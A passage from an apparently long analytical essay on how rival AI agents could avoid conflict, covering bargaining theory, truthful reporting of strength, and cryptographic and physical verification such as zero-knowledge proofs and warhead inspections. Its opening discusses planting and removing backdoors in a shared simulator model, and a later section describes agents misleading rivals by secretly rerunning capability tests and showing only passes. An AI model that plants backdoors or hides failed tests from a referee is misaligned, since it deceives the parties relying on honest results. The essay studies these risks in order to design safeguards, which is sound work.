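A could still try to plant a backdoor by corrupting the labels on the training examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor installed only in this way can't be protected by a secret key, because the training that teaches the model to recognise the trigger would teach B's model too. If B has the weights and as many labelled examples of the trigger as A used, it can work out the rule. But B may have no such examples until A has used the backdoor. The proof does not cover backdoors planted through the weights, the randomness of training, or training inputs that A designed specially, which is why the steps above take those choices away from both sides.

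Users can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gets a random 15% of its calculations wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The user never asks for x + y directly, so an error on that pair does no harm, and the program's calculations vary with u. Repeating this and taking the most common answer removes most of the remaining errors. The proofs for machine learning models require the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, and the outcomes of fights may not follow one. Rounding the inputs would destroy a signature in the final digits, but A could design a backdoor that responds to a range of similar inputs.

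The safest choice may be a model small enough for both sides to read in full. A combat equation with four inputs leaves little room for a backdoor. It would probably be less accurate than a large neural network, which neither side could check. But if the losses from fighting are large enough to allow an error of 0.1, A and B may still prefer the equation.

### What audits can still find

Tests can't be relied on to find a backdoor that needs a secret key, but they can find ordinary bias. One method, which *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) develops for AI judges, is to compare mistakes. Suppose the simulator, A's model and B's model each get 100 of 500 test questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, any two would share about 20. Some extra overlap is normal because some questions are hard for everyone, but if the simulator shares 60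 errors with A's model and only 25 with B's, it is probably related to A's.

A and B can also have an unrelated model repeat the work, or hide the names of the two sides. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of how language models treat different countries in international conflicts, did both to check its AI judge. A second judge from another model family produced the same main conclusions, and masking the countries' names changed the scores only slightly.

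The simplest test is to swap the two sides' forces and run the simulator again. If it first gives A a 0.6 chance of winning, it should give A a 0.4 chance after the swap. If it gives A 0.5 instead, it is biased towards whichever side is called A. A and B can correct for this by averaging the chances it gives the same force under each name. A's original force gets 0.6 under the name A and 0.5 under the name B, so its corrected chance is (0.6 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.55. This removes a bias attached to the name, but not one attached to the forces, such as overrating the kind of weapon that only A has.

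## Getting truthful reports of strength

A simulator has to get much of its information about each side's strength from that side, which has a reason to exaggerate.

### Why unchecked reports fail

Suppose each side is strong or weak with equal chance, and only that side knows its type. A strong side beats a weak one with probability 0.8, and two sides of the same type are evenly matched. The stake is 100 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 10, so the war payoffs are as follows.

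| | Against a weak rival | Against a strong rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong side | 70 | 40 | 55 |
| Weak side | 40 | 10 | 25 |

Suppose the simulator accepts both reports as true and divides the stake in proportion to each side's chance of winning, so that a strong side gets 80 against a weak one and evenly matched sides get 50 each. An honest weak side gets 50 against a weak opponent and 20 against a strong one, which averages 35. If it claims to be strong, it gets 80 or 50, which averages 65. Every weak side therefore lies, and every verdict is 50–50. But a strong side expects 55 from fighting and won't accept 50. Since either side can start a fight alone, they fight whenever at least one is strong, which happens three times in four.

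No settlement rule that always avoids a fight can fix this. Under such a rule, a side's share depends on what it reports, not on its real strength. If claiming to be strong brought a larger expected share, weak sides would claim it too, so strong and weak sides must expect the same share. A strong side needs at least 55, so A and B must each get at least 55 on average, whether they are strong or weak. That adds up to at least 110, but the stake is only 100.

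If fighting cost each side 15, a strong side would expect to net 50 from it, so both sides would accept an equal split. A procedure that always avoids fighting therefore becomes possible once the total cost reaches 30. At the present total of 20, an outside party could make up the shortfall by adding 10 to the stake.

Fining any side that claims to be strong doesn't help, because sides that really are strong would pay the fine too and still need 55 after paying it. Fey and Ramsay (2008), in *Mechanism Design Goes to War*, prove more generally that if no peaceful procedure can divide the whole stake, letting a third party take some of it away doesn't make one possible.

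A and B can do better if they commit early or can check part of what they are told. If they commit to an equal split before learning their own types, both gain, because each expects only 40 from fighting, the average of 55 and 25. If inspectors could instead rule out the largest differences, so that the strongest remaining type beat the weakest with probability 0.7 rather than 0.8, a strong side would expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and would accept half.

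### How general the problem is

The two-type case is an example of a theorem that covers every way of bargaining, including offers and counteroffers, mediation, and simulation. The proof relies on the economist Roger Myerson's revelation principle. In an equilibrium of a bargaining procedure, neither side gains by changing only its own strategy. For every such equilibrium, there is a simpler procedure with the same results, in which each side just reports its type and does best by reporting it honestly. So if no procedure of this simpler kind always avoids a fight, no procedure of any kind does.

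Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, use this to find exactly when peace is possible. They assume that:

- both sides know what fighting would cost each of them
- each side's strength is private and unrelated to the other's, though both know how likely each type is
- extra strength never lowers a side's chance of winning, and sometimes raises it
- settlements divide the whole stake
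- agreements are voluntary, so either side can still fight after seeing the settlement.

In the example, the difference between the strongest possible A's average chance of winning and A's average chance against the strongest possible B is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.3. If the total cost of fighting, as a fraction of the stake, is below this difference, every procedure carries some risk of a fight. If it is equal or higher, at least one procedure carries none.

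The tolerance rule gives the same threshold. Two strong sides each put their own chance of winning at 0.65, and the sum of 1.3 exceeds the limit of 1.2. The theorem also shows that no amount of unverified talk can reliably bring those beliefs closer together.

The sides may not use a peaceful procedure even when one exists. Suppose only B knows A's chance of winning, and A thinks it is equally likely to be anything from 0.4 to 0.8. If fighting costs each side 10, a fixed 50–50 split is just enough to prevent a fight, because A expects 50 from fighting and so does the strongest possible B. But if A can make a single final demand, its best choice is 70, which B rejects half the time. A's best demand would avoid every fight only if the total cost of fighting were at least 40.

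### Secrets about costs are less harmful

If A and B both know that A would win with probability 0.6 and keep only their costs of fighting secret, both will accept a 60–40 split. Fighting would give A an expected 60 minus its costs and B an expected 40 minus its costs, so the split is better for both, however small those costs are.

Fey and Ramsay prove that when the cost of fighting might be as low as zero, any procedure that always avoids a fight must resemble this one in giving each side an expected share equal to its chance of winning, whatever its costs. A determined side therefore gets no more than a reluctant one with the same chance of winning. Determination can get a side more only in procedures that sometimes lead to fighting.

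This makes the simulator's job easier, because it doesn't need information about costs. In the earlier case where B's cost was either 10 or 30, A risked a fight because it could choose its own demand and hoped to profit from B's weakness. A settlement rule based only on the chance of winning removes that choice. But A may not want such a rule, because it would get 60 under the rule and could safely get 70 by making a final demand.

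Secrets about strength do more harm than secrets about costs because B's strength affects A's war payoff as well as B's own. A would do much worse in a fight than it expected if B turned out to be strong, but no worse if B turned out to have low costs.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed a similar result for trade in 1983. When a buyer and a seller each keep their valuation of a good private, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy can guarantee that they trade whenever trade would benefit both. Their proof requires some chance that the seller values the good more than the buyer does, in which case no sale should happen. In a conflict, there is always a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting, and both know this, but they may still fail to reach one.

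### Why some risk of a fight keeps reports honest

Since A and B can't rule out every fight, they can look for the procedure that allows the fewest. *Conflict and the Social Contract* (Bester and Wärneryd, 2006) studies binding arbitration. Each side knows its own type when it decides whether to take part, and must accept the result once it agrees. Binding agreements alone don't remove the problem, because a strong side still won't join unless it expects at least 55.

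Their model has a fight destroy part of the stake instead of charging each side a fixed cost, but it can reproduce the payoffs in the table above. The best procedure for those payoffs is:

| Reports | Result |
|---|---|
| Both weak | 50–50 |
| One strong, one weak | 70–30 |
| Both strong | they fight |

A weak side that tells the truth gets 50 against a weak rival and 30 against a strong one, for an average of 40. If it claims to be strong, it gets 70 against a weak rival but ends up in a fight worth only 10 to it against a strong one. Its average is still 40, so it gains nothing by lying. A strong side averages 55, just enough to make taking part worthwhile. A and B now fight one time in four instead of three times in four.

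A fight between two strong sides is wasteful, since each would rather have 50 than the 40 it expects from fighting. But without that fight, a false claim of strength would carry no risk.

Arbitration prevents fewer fights as fighting becomes less destructive. In an example with four levels of strength, Bester and Wärneryd calculate the lowest possible chance of a fight:

| Share of the stake a fight destroys | Lowest possible chance of a fight |
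|---|---|
| 27% | 11% |
| 25% | 21% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 15% | 53% |
| 10% | 83% |

This is a problem for agents that could seize something from each other with little damage, for example by taking over a data centre without harming the hardware.

The risk of fighting is greatest when a strong side thinks its rival is probably weak. In the two-type case, once the chance that a rival is strong reaches two thirds, a strong side expects no more than 50 from fighting, so an equal split always works.

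### How a mediator can manage without enforcement

AI agents may have no arbitrator that can force them to accept a result. This makes no difference in the example, because a strong side that learns its rival is weak has been offered 70, the same amount it expects from fighting. Enforcement matters once strong sides are somewhat more common.

Suppose each side is strong with probability 0.6. The best arbitrator gives a strong side about 63 against a weak one and lets two strong sides fight five times in nine. Without enforcement, a strong side offered 63 would realise that its rival was weak and fight for 70.

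Hörner and colleagues show how a mediator can get around this by keeping the reports secret. When one side is strong and the other weak, the mediator proposes 70–30 two times in three and 50–50 the rest of the time. The strong side still averages about 63. When it is offered 50, it can't tell whether its rival is weak or is another strong side that got the same offer. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the rival is weak is one third, so fighting is worth

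1/3 × 70 + 2/3 × 40 = 50.

The strong side therefore gains nothing by refusing. The overall chance of a fight is 20%, exactly the same as under arbitration.

If A and B instead announced their types to each other, the best they could do would be 30%. A strong side that heard its rival admit it was weak would insist on 70 every time. Weak sides would then gain more by claiming to be strong, so two strong sides would have to fight more often to keep weak ones honest.

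The mediator must sometimes be committed to walking away from a dispute. That is hard for a person who wants peace, and both sides may expect the mediator to give in. Hörner and colleagues find that without this commitment, mediation may do no better than direct talks, and that neither side would agree to arbitration. A simulator might do better, since A and B can fix in advance the code that decides when it makes no proposal. But A and B must also be unable to reach a deal by themselves afterwards. Otherwise, a weak side would expect a false claim of strength to end in a deal instead of a fight.

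### Checking one report against the other

In all of these cases, A's type gives no information about B's. But the two are often related, and a simulator can use that relationship to detect lies.

Fey and Ramsay consider two sides with a stake of 100 between them, each of which knows its own war payoff. The two payoffs always add up to less than 100, and every such pair is equally likely. If A's payoff is 50, B's could be anything from 0 to 50. Each side reports its payoff to the simulator and receives the amount it reported. If the reports add up to 100 or more, at least one side has lied, and each side's payoff is its own figure minus 100.

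Suppose A claims 60 instead of 50. Four times in five it gets 60, but one time in five B's honest figure is above 40, the total exceeds 100, and A loses 40. A's average falls from 50 to 40, so A does better by reporting honestly.

This procedure needs a third party strong enough to collect the penalty, because a side facing a loss of 40 would rather fight. In the same model, no procedure can guarantee peace if either side can refuse the settlement after seeing it. Whether comparing the two sides' reports is enough therefore depends on whether both can bind themselves to accept the settlement.

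### When the verdict reveals a hidden weapon

So far, reports have affected only how A and B divide the stake, but some secrets also lose their value once the other side learns of them. *Belief Management and Optimal Arbitration* (2019) points out that earlier models of arbitration leave this out by assuming that what the sides learn doesn't change what they do after a settlement fails.

Suppose A thinks it would win with probability 0.8, but B has found a serious flaw in A's software that makes their chances equal. Both sides report to a simulator that keeps their secrets, and it returns 0.5. A knows its own strength, so it concludes that B must have a hidden advantage. If A can still refuse the settlement, it can find and repair the flaw, restore its chance to 0.8, and expect 70 from fighting instead of the 50 it was offered. B then loses its advantage and gains nothing from having reported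 it.

Participants in an online discussion of this problem suggested that, before the simulation, both sides sign a treaty for each possible verdict. A would still learn about the weapon, but it would have to make the concessions that a war would have forced on it, without the destruction. One participant objected that A might never sign, since it could offer B only the terms that A's own estimate justified while looking for flaws.

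Another participant turned the objection into a game between Alice and Bob. Bob has a secret exploit with probability one half, and Alice can spend 3 to prepare, which makes the exploit useless. If Bob has the exploit and Alice hasn't prepared, they are equally likely to win a fight. Otherwise Alice wins. The loser hands over 20 to the winner, and fighting also reduces the winner's payoff by 2 and the loser's by 10.

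Bob moves first. He can attack at once, hand over 20 without a fight, or propose binding arbitration, which gives Alice 20 if he has no exploit and nothing if he has one. If he makes an offer, Alice can accept it, fight immediately, or prepare and then fight. Her payoffs if Bob always proposes arbitration are:

| Alice's response | Bob has no exploit | Bob has the exploit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
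| Accept | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| Fight unprepared | 18 | −6 | 6 |
| Prepare, then fight | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Alice does better by preparing, so always proposing and accepting arbitration is not an equilibrium. Suspecting that Bob has an exploit is enough reason for her to prepare, even if she hasn't seen a verdict.

The game has 17 equilibria, and all of them involve some fighting. In the ones best for Alice, Bob always proposes arbitration when he has no exploit, but when he has one, he attacks immediately two-thirds of the time. Alice accepts four-fifths of his proposals and prepares for war after the rest. They fight almost half the time.

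This result depends heavily on the numbers. If preparing reduced Alice's payoff by at least 8, or if the chance of an exploit were no more than one in four, she would have no reason to turn down arbitration, and both could rely on it. Signing treaties first is therefore a good plan when hidden weapons are rare or hard to counter, but a poor one when a side that suspects a weapon can easily defend itself against it.

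### What changes when sides can prove their strength

A side that can prove its type doesn't need the other side to take its word for it. How AI agents could do this is a separate problem, but even when perfect proof is possible, the sides don't always report honestly.

The optimistic argument is called unravelling and goes back to work by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom in 1981. Suppose B's chance of winning is 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6, each equally likely, and B can prove the true figure without any loss. If B stays silent, the simulator uses the average, 0.4, so a B with a chance of 0.6 will provide proof. The simulator can then infer that a silent B has a chance of 0.2 or 0.4, which averages 0.3, so a B with 0.4 will provide proof too. Only a B with 0.2 stays silent, and the simulator can therefore infer its chance from its silence.

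In the two-type case, strong sides prove their strength, and the simulator treats any side that doesn't as weak. Splitting the stake in proportion to each side's chance of winning then gives a strong side 65 on average and a weak side 35, and nobody fights. Before learning its type, each side expects 50, compared with 47.5 under the best arbitration without proof. But a side that already knows it is weak would prefer that arbitration, because it would get 40 instead of 35.

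Unravelling can fail when proof is too costly. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), which studies company managers who decide what to tell investors, finds that the cost of disclosure stops unravelling only if it is so high that a manager would do better by letting investors assume the worst. In a conflict, a lower cost is enough, because a side can fight instead of proving its strength. A strong side gets 65 by proving its strength and expects 55 from fighting, so it will refuse to provide proof that costs more than 10. A large military demonstration, or a computation that ties up much of an agent's hardware, could easily cost that much.

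Unravelling can also fail when silence has an innocent explanation. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) describes a common finding that unravelling breaks down when nobody else knows how much evidence a side has and the side can't prove that it has no more. If some strong sides can't prove their strength, a weak side can stay silent and pretend to be one of them.

An agent can also mislead by hiding its failed tests. Suppose a weak agent passes a capability test by luck 20% of the time. If it secretly takes the test ten times and shows only its best result, it has an 89% chance of presenting a pass. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a party that publicly commits to one test but can secretly run more. It finds that being able to run extra tests can hurt that party if the other side is unsure enough about how many it could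 run. A and B should both want a referee to run the tests and record every attempt.

An agent can also steer a rival by telling the truth. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) considers a cautious player A, who judges each option by its worst possible outcome. In one example, A avoids an option because of what B might do next, and B gets a payoff of 2. If B instead truthfully commits to a different response, ruling out the outcome A feared, A changes its choice and B gets 3. A simulator should therefore ask both sides for a fixed list of facts, so that neither can choose which facts to disclose.

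### When disclosure does harm

Even successful unravelling can leave a side worse off. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, give an example with a defender who is equally likely to be strong or weak. An AI that wants to help the defender can publicly prove which it is. The attacker then chooses what to do. The payoffs are:

| Attacker's choice | Strong defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff against it | Weak defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff against it |
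|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay away | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Minor attack | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Major attack | 0 | −2 | −10 | 3 |

Without the AI, the attacker doesn't know the defender's type, and a minor attack is its best choice on average. The defender gets 2 either way.

With the AI, a strong defender is better off because the AI proves the defender's strength and the attacker stays away. But the attacker now knows that a defender is weak if the AI hasn't proved otherwise, and launches a major attack. The defender gets 3 half the time and −10 the other half, an average of −3.5. If the AI could commit in advance to saying nothing, the defender would get 2 again. It can't credibly commit to this in the model, because once it sees that the defender is strong, it has an incentive to reveal that strength.

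The harm comes from giving the attacker information without binding the attacker to a settlement. So before A and B prove their strength to each other, they should agree on what happens to a side that turns out to be weak.

### Disclosing only to a rival that has bound itself

A side can expose itself to attack by proving its strength. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, describe a country that could prove its army is strong by letting in foreign inspectors, but the inspectors would also learn which of two places is its weak point. Its rival would launch a surprise attack if it knew the weak point, but wouldn't risk guessing, because attacking the wrong place would do it too much harm. The strong country therefore keeps the inspectors out, and the two go to war if the rival thinks the country is probably weak.

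Unravelling fails here even though proof is free and completely reliable. If proof would raise B's share by 15 but B would lose 25 in a surprise attack on the weak point, B would rather stay silent. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) shows that in a broad class of games with reliable evidence, the possible outcomes range from full disclosure to none.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side submit a program that reads the other's program before revealing anything. In the case above, it would work as follows:

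1. A's program commits to accept the agreed settlement and leave B's weak point alone, provided that B's program is the agreed one.
2. B's program checks that A's program contains this commitment, and only then reveals B's type.
3. Both programs carry out the settlement for the types they have revealed.
4. If either side submits a different program, the other reveals nothing to it and punishes it, for example by fighting.

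They prove that such programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each type of each player at least a minimum expected payoff. That minimum is what the type could secure if the other players hid their own types and tried to make its payoff as low as possible. This includes every efficient outcome that meets the minimum, so two sides with private strengths can avoid fighting altogether. The earlier impossibility result doesn't apply, because a weak side can't copy a strong side's report when reports must be true.

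The programs must also avoid waiting for each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an earlier solution in which each program occasionally cooperates without simulating its opponent. In that version, a player could still gain a very small amount by switching programs.

Conditional programs could help Alice and Bob too. Suppose Bob's program attacks at once unless Alice's program accepts arbitration. If Alice is unprepared, she expects 6 from that fight and 10 from arbitration, so she accepts. But this works only if Bob can commit before she has a chance to prepare, because once prepared she can secure 15 by fighting and has no reason to accept 10.

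These results are an upper limit on what AI agents could achieve, and DiGiovanni and Clifton say that current systems lack the necessary abilities. The results also rest on the assumption that a revealed type is always true. As with Tennenholtz's programs, A and B would still have to choose among many possible outcomes. An agent that can prove its strength without revealing the details of its weak points would need less from its rival.

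## Checking that declared capabilities are real

A side that demonstrates its strength usually helps its rival prepare. Inspectors who count A's processors, for example, also see how A connects and guards them. Cryptographers have found ways to prove a claim while revealing very little else. These methods work well for some kinds of strength, but nobody has found a good way to prove that a rival is hiding nothing.

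### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment fixes a claim without revealing it. Suppose A has 150,000 processors and wants to put that number on record before it hears what B declares. A runs the number and a long random string through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code, and sends B the code. In practice, nobody can work back from the code to the text or find a second text with the same code. When A later reveals the number and the string, B recomputes the code and checks that it matches. The random string stops B from finding the number early by hashing every number up to a million and comparing the codes.

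The AI company Anthropic (2026) publishes hashes of the details of software flaws that its models find, so that anyone can check that the details it publishes later have not changed. In early November its public ledger held 7,349 hashes, one per flaw. A matching hash does not show that the details are correct. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of the models' candidate flaws and confirmed about 94%. The ledger's dates come from Anthropic's own records, so rivals should send each other their hashes directly.

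A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Garfinkel (2021), in *A Tour of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies*, gives the example of Alice, who wants to convince Bob that two cups hold the same number of balls without telling him how many.

1. Alice secretly puts some balls in a bucket, say 5,212.
2. She announces how many balls the bucket will hold after she pours in either cup, which is 5,249. This is her commitment.
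3. Bob picks a cup at random, and Alice pours it in.
4. Bob counts the balls in the bucket.

If the cups hold 37 and 40, no announcement can be right for both, so Bob catches Alice half the time. If they repeat the procedure with a new secret number each time, a false claim goes undetected for ten rounds with probability 1/1,024. Bob learns almost nothing about the cups because he doesn't know how many balls were already in the bucket. But Alice has to choose her secret number from a wide range, because if the total were only 40, Bob would know that the cup held at most 40.

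Garfinkel notes that if people can practically prove a mathematical statement, they can also give a zero-knowledge proof of it. An interactive proof convinces only the party taking part in it, while anyone can check a published non-interactive proof. Rivals may prefer interactive proofs, because if agent A published a proof of its strength, its rival B could pass it to A's other enemies. Some of the shortest non-interactive proofs also need a setup step that produces secret data. Anyone who keeps that data can forge proofs, so neither A nor B should run the step alone.

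### Comparing warheads without looking inside

Nuclear inspectors face a physical version of the same problem. A country that promises to dismantle a warhead has to show that it is real without revealing its secret design. Earlier proposals relied on an information barrier, a device that measures the warhead and shows the inspector only whether it passed. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston object that such barriers make inspection equipment much more complex and hard to certify. The owner has to be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector has to be sure nobody has rigged it.

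The three researchers' alternative, which they published in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), avoids measuring the secret at all:

1. The two sides choose a reference item that both accept as a real warhead, such as one from a deployed missile that the inspector picked. The host claims that a second item is identical.
2. The host secretly preloads two arrays of detectors, which record neutrons as bubbles. Each array starts with a negative of the reference warhead's image, with more bubbles where the warhead would block neutrons and fewer where it would let them through.
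3. The inspector decides at random which array goes behind which item.
4. A machine fires neutrons through both items. If they match, the image and its negative cancel out, and every detector ends up with about the same count.

The inspector therefore sees two flat images with some random noise. In Glaser and Goldston's (2015) simulations, the maximum count was 5,000. Random variation at that level is about 70 counts, so a single detector could not reliably reveal a difference much smaller than 1.4%.

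A host with a fake could preload one array with the fake's own negative. That works only if the inspector puts that array behind the fake. Otherwise the images don't cancel and a pattern appears. The inspector has a one-half chance of catching the fake in each round, so the chance that it escapes five rounds is 1 in 32. The inspector could also learn part of the secret design from a failed test, which gives the host another reason not to cheat and a reason to prepare the arrays carefully.

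Later work moved from simulation to real measurements. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) used detectors without electronics to confirm that two objects were identical while revealing neither their shape nor their composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) described a method that also compares isotopes, since a fake might have the right shape but the wrong kind of uranium.

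These tests work only if the reference item is genuine, because a fake will pass if it matches a fake reference. They also don't measure how many other warheads the host has.

### Proving that a secret software flaw exists

The flaw that B found in A's software, from the earlier example, is a harder case, because B's advantage disappears once A repairs it. B needs to prove that it can break in without showing how. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for work on this problem under a programme called SIEVE. The general method is as follows:

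1. Both sides agree on the exact program and on what counts as a break-in, such as a lock opening without its key.
2. A compiler turns the running of the program into a long list of equations that link the machine's state before and after each instruction.
3. The prover runs the program on its secret input, then gives a zero-knowledge proof that the run satisfies every equation and ends in a break-in.
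4. The other side checks the proof.

DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) announced early results from teams led by the companies Galois and Trail of Bits. In one demonstration, described in SpaceWar's reprint of the announcement, researchers proved that they could open a smart lock without revealing the flaw they used. Perez's *Zero-knowledge Proofs of Binary Exploitability* reports that a simple flaw, which took 1,000 instructions to trigger, needed 30 seconds and an 85 MB proof, while a more complex one, which took 12,000 instructions, needed about six minutes and 1.1 GB. An ordinary processor runs 12,000 instructions in a few millionths of a second. Green, Hall-Andersen and colleagues (2022) showed that the prover doesn't need the program's source code, which matters because rivals rarely have each other's.

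Proofs have become roughly ten times faster since then, according to Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*:

| Program with the flaw | Earlier proving time | Time in March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 17 minutes (2020) | 1 minute 33 seconds |
| FFmpeg, a video tool | 1 hour 47 minutes (2021) | 10 minutes 29 seconds |
| OpenSSL, an encryption tool | 2 days 23 hours (2022) | 7 hours 45 minutes |

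Some flaws appear only after a very long run. Galois' *Introducing Cheesecloth* (2024) mentions one that took 10 trillion processor cycles. Proving it step by step would have taken decades or even centuries. Galois made the proof feasible by using symbols in place of specific values, which condenses the program's behaviour.

### What a proof of a secret gives away

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals that its statement is true, and knowing this may be enough to help a rival. In March 2026 Google researchers announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the encryption that protects most cryptocurrencies using fewer computing resources. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that Google published a zero-knowledge proof so that others could verify the result without learning the method. An outside researcher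 matched the result about two months later.

Gidney, who worked on the Google result, had expected this (*The French have the Quantum Circuits*, 2026). Google's earlier papers contained most of the key ideas, and the outsider put them together. Gidney also gives more general reasons why such secrets don't last. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, makes the solution easier to find because they know it exists, and reveals who could be threatened for the answer.

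If B proves that it can break into a particular program, A knows where to search. Anthropic's models found almost 38,000 candidate flaws in open-source software in about a year, so a capable A might find B's flaw quickly. B could instead prove that it can break into at least one of 20 programs, which would give A much more to search, but A could still replace or isolate all 20. It is safer for B to prove nothing until A's program has bound itself to the settlement, as in the previous section.

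### Forged proofs

A proof that a program ran and gave a certain answer doesn't show that the program checked the right thing. Google's checking program simulated the secret quantum method on 9,024 random inputs and counted the operations it used. *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how Trail of Bits found bugs in that program and produced a false proof that beat Google's figures and passed Google's own check. The false proof put the number of the most demanding operations at zero, when the real number was almost six million. Google has fixed the bugs, and its scientific result still stands.

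The general-purpose systems that produce such proofs also have bugs. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in systems already in use, all since patched. The underlying mathematics can fail as well. Google's paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), notes that a large enough quantum computer could forge the paper's proof, because the proof relies on the same kind of encryption that the method breaks.

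One strength an agent might want to prove is skill at finding software flaws, but an agent that is very good at this is also the most likely to find a flaw in the checking program. A and B should therefore keep that program short and let each side attack it before either relies on it.

### Proving what an AI model can do

A's strength may depend mostly on how capable its AI model is. To prove a benchmark score, A first commits to the model's weights. B then chooses the test questions, so A can't tune the model to them or swap in a different model. Finally, A proves that the committed model gave each answer. A benchmark could in principle test hacking, planning or anything else that can be scored.

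This was impractical for large models until recently. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes zkLLM, the first system to handle a language model with 13 billion parameters, and newer systems are much faster:

| System | Parameters in the model | Approximate proving time per token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | under 0.44 seconds | yes |
| Sable (2026) | 32 billion | 0.023 seconds | no |
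| FlashProve (2026) | 400.7 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 0.009 seconds | yes |

The tests used different hardware and text lengths, so the figures are only roughly comparable. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) puts the price of a proof for 4,096 tokens at 6.4 cents on one graphics processor. A test of 1,000 questions, each with a prompt and answer totaling that length, would therefore cost about $64 and take about 26 hours. Each Sable proof leaks a little information about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, avoids this leak.

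*Beyond Training* (2026), a review from September, concluded that such proofs needed more research before companies could use them with the largest models, because they take far too much computing power. FlashProve reduces the computing power needed, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts FlashProve's proving time at 71 to 93 times what a normal server needs to process the same prompt. That overhead would be impractical for a company that had to prove every answer to every customer, but it matters much less to A and B because they need to prove only one test.

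Faster methods check less of the computation or reveal more of the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) commits to a model's whole computation in about 6 milliseconds, while zkLLM takes more than six minutes to prove a 7-billion-parameter model's answer. The verifier then checks one path through the network and has to see the weights on that path. Song's system hides the weights and checks random samples of the work, but at its default setting a provider could skip almost half of the computation without breaking the rules. A stricter setting needs more samples, which take more time.

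The proof may also be about a slightly different model from the one A would use in a fight, because Sable and FlashProve both replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. With Sable, the 32-billion-parameter model's most likely next token matches the original's about 86% of the time. On two newer models, the change lowered scores on a general knowledge test by at most 1.6 percentage points, which is probably small enough for A and B to ignore. Long tasks are a bigger concern, because Sable's longest proof covers 16,384 tokens and an agent running a cyberattack for hours could easily produce millions.

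### Counting processors and checking training

A benchmark score measures how good A's model is, but not how many copies A can run. That depends on computing power, which is easier to check because processors are physical objects.

Suppose A declares 150,000 processors, but a tenth of them don't exist. If inspectors ask to see 50 at random, the chance that all 50 are real is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If only 1% don't exist, the inspectors will find nothing missing 60% of the time, but a lie that small would barely change the verdict. Instead of letting inspectors in, A can complete a calculation that B chooses at short notice and that needs 150,000 processors for an hour. This shows only that A had the use of that many processors for an hour, and A could have rented them.

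Researchers have proposed similar checks for AI treaties, which might limit how large a model anyone may train. Under a plan Yonadav Shavit published in 2023, AI chips would regularly save a short fingerprint of the weights they were working on. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, then repeat short stretches of the declared training run to confirm that it produces those fingerprints. They would also track chips from the factory, so that an owner couldn't leave some undeclared.

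A zero-knowledge proof of training would hide the developer's data and methods from inspectors, but it is still far too slow for a complete training run. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports up to 130.6 seconds of proving work per 512-token sample for models of up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, covering a trillion tokens of training text would take about 8,000 years, so inspectors would have to rely on spot checks. Governments would probably accept a proof system that slowed training by a few per cent, but not one that doubled its cost.

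### What nuclear inspections achieved

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, shows that rivals can check much of what they declare to each other without this cryptography. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year, they exchanged figures on their missiles, bombers and launchers, and in between they notified each other of changes. Each could also make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. At a missile base, the inspectors chose a missile and counted the objects on its front end, which the host had covered to hide their design. The inspectors did not need to confirm that each object was a real warhead, because a fake would have counted toward the host's own limit.

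By early 2023 the two countries had carried out more than 300 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. But inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed under the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. Each country then had to rely on its own satellites and other intelligence to count the other's weapons.

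A and B could lose their inspections in the same way, and their information would go out of date much faster than a count of missile silos, because developers update AI models often.

### Hidden reserves and resolve

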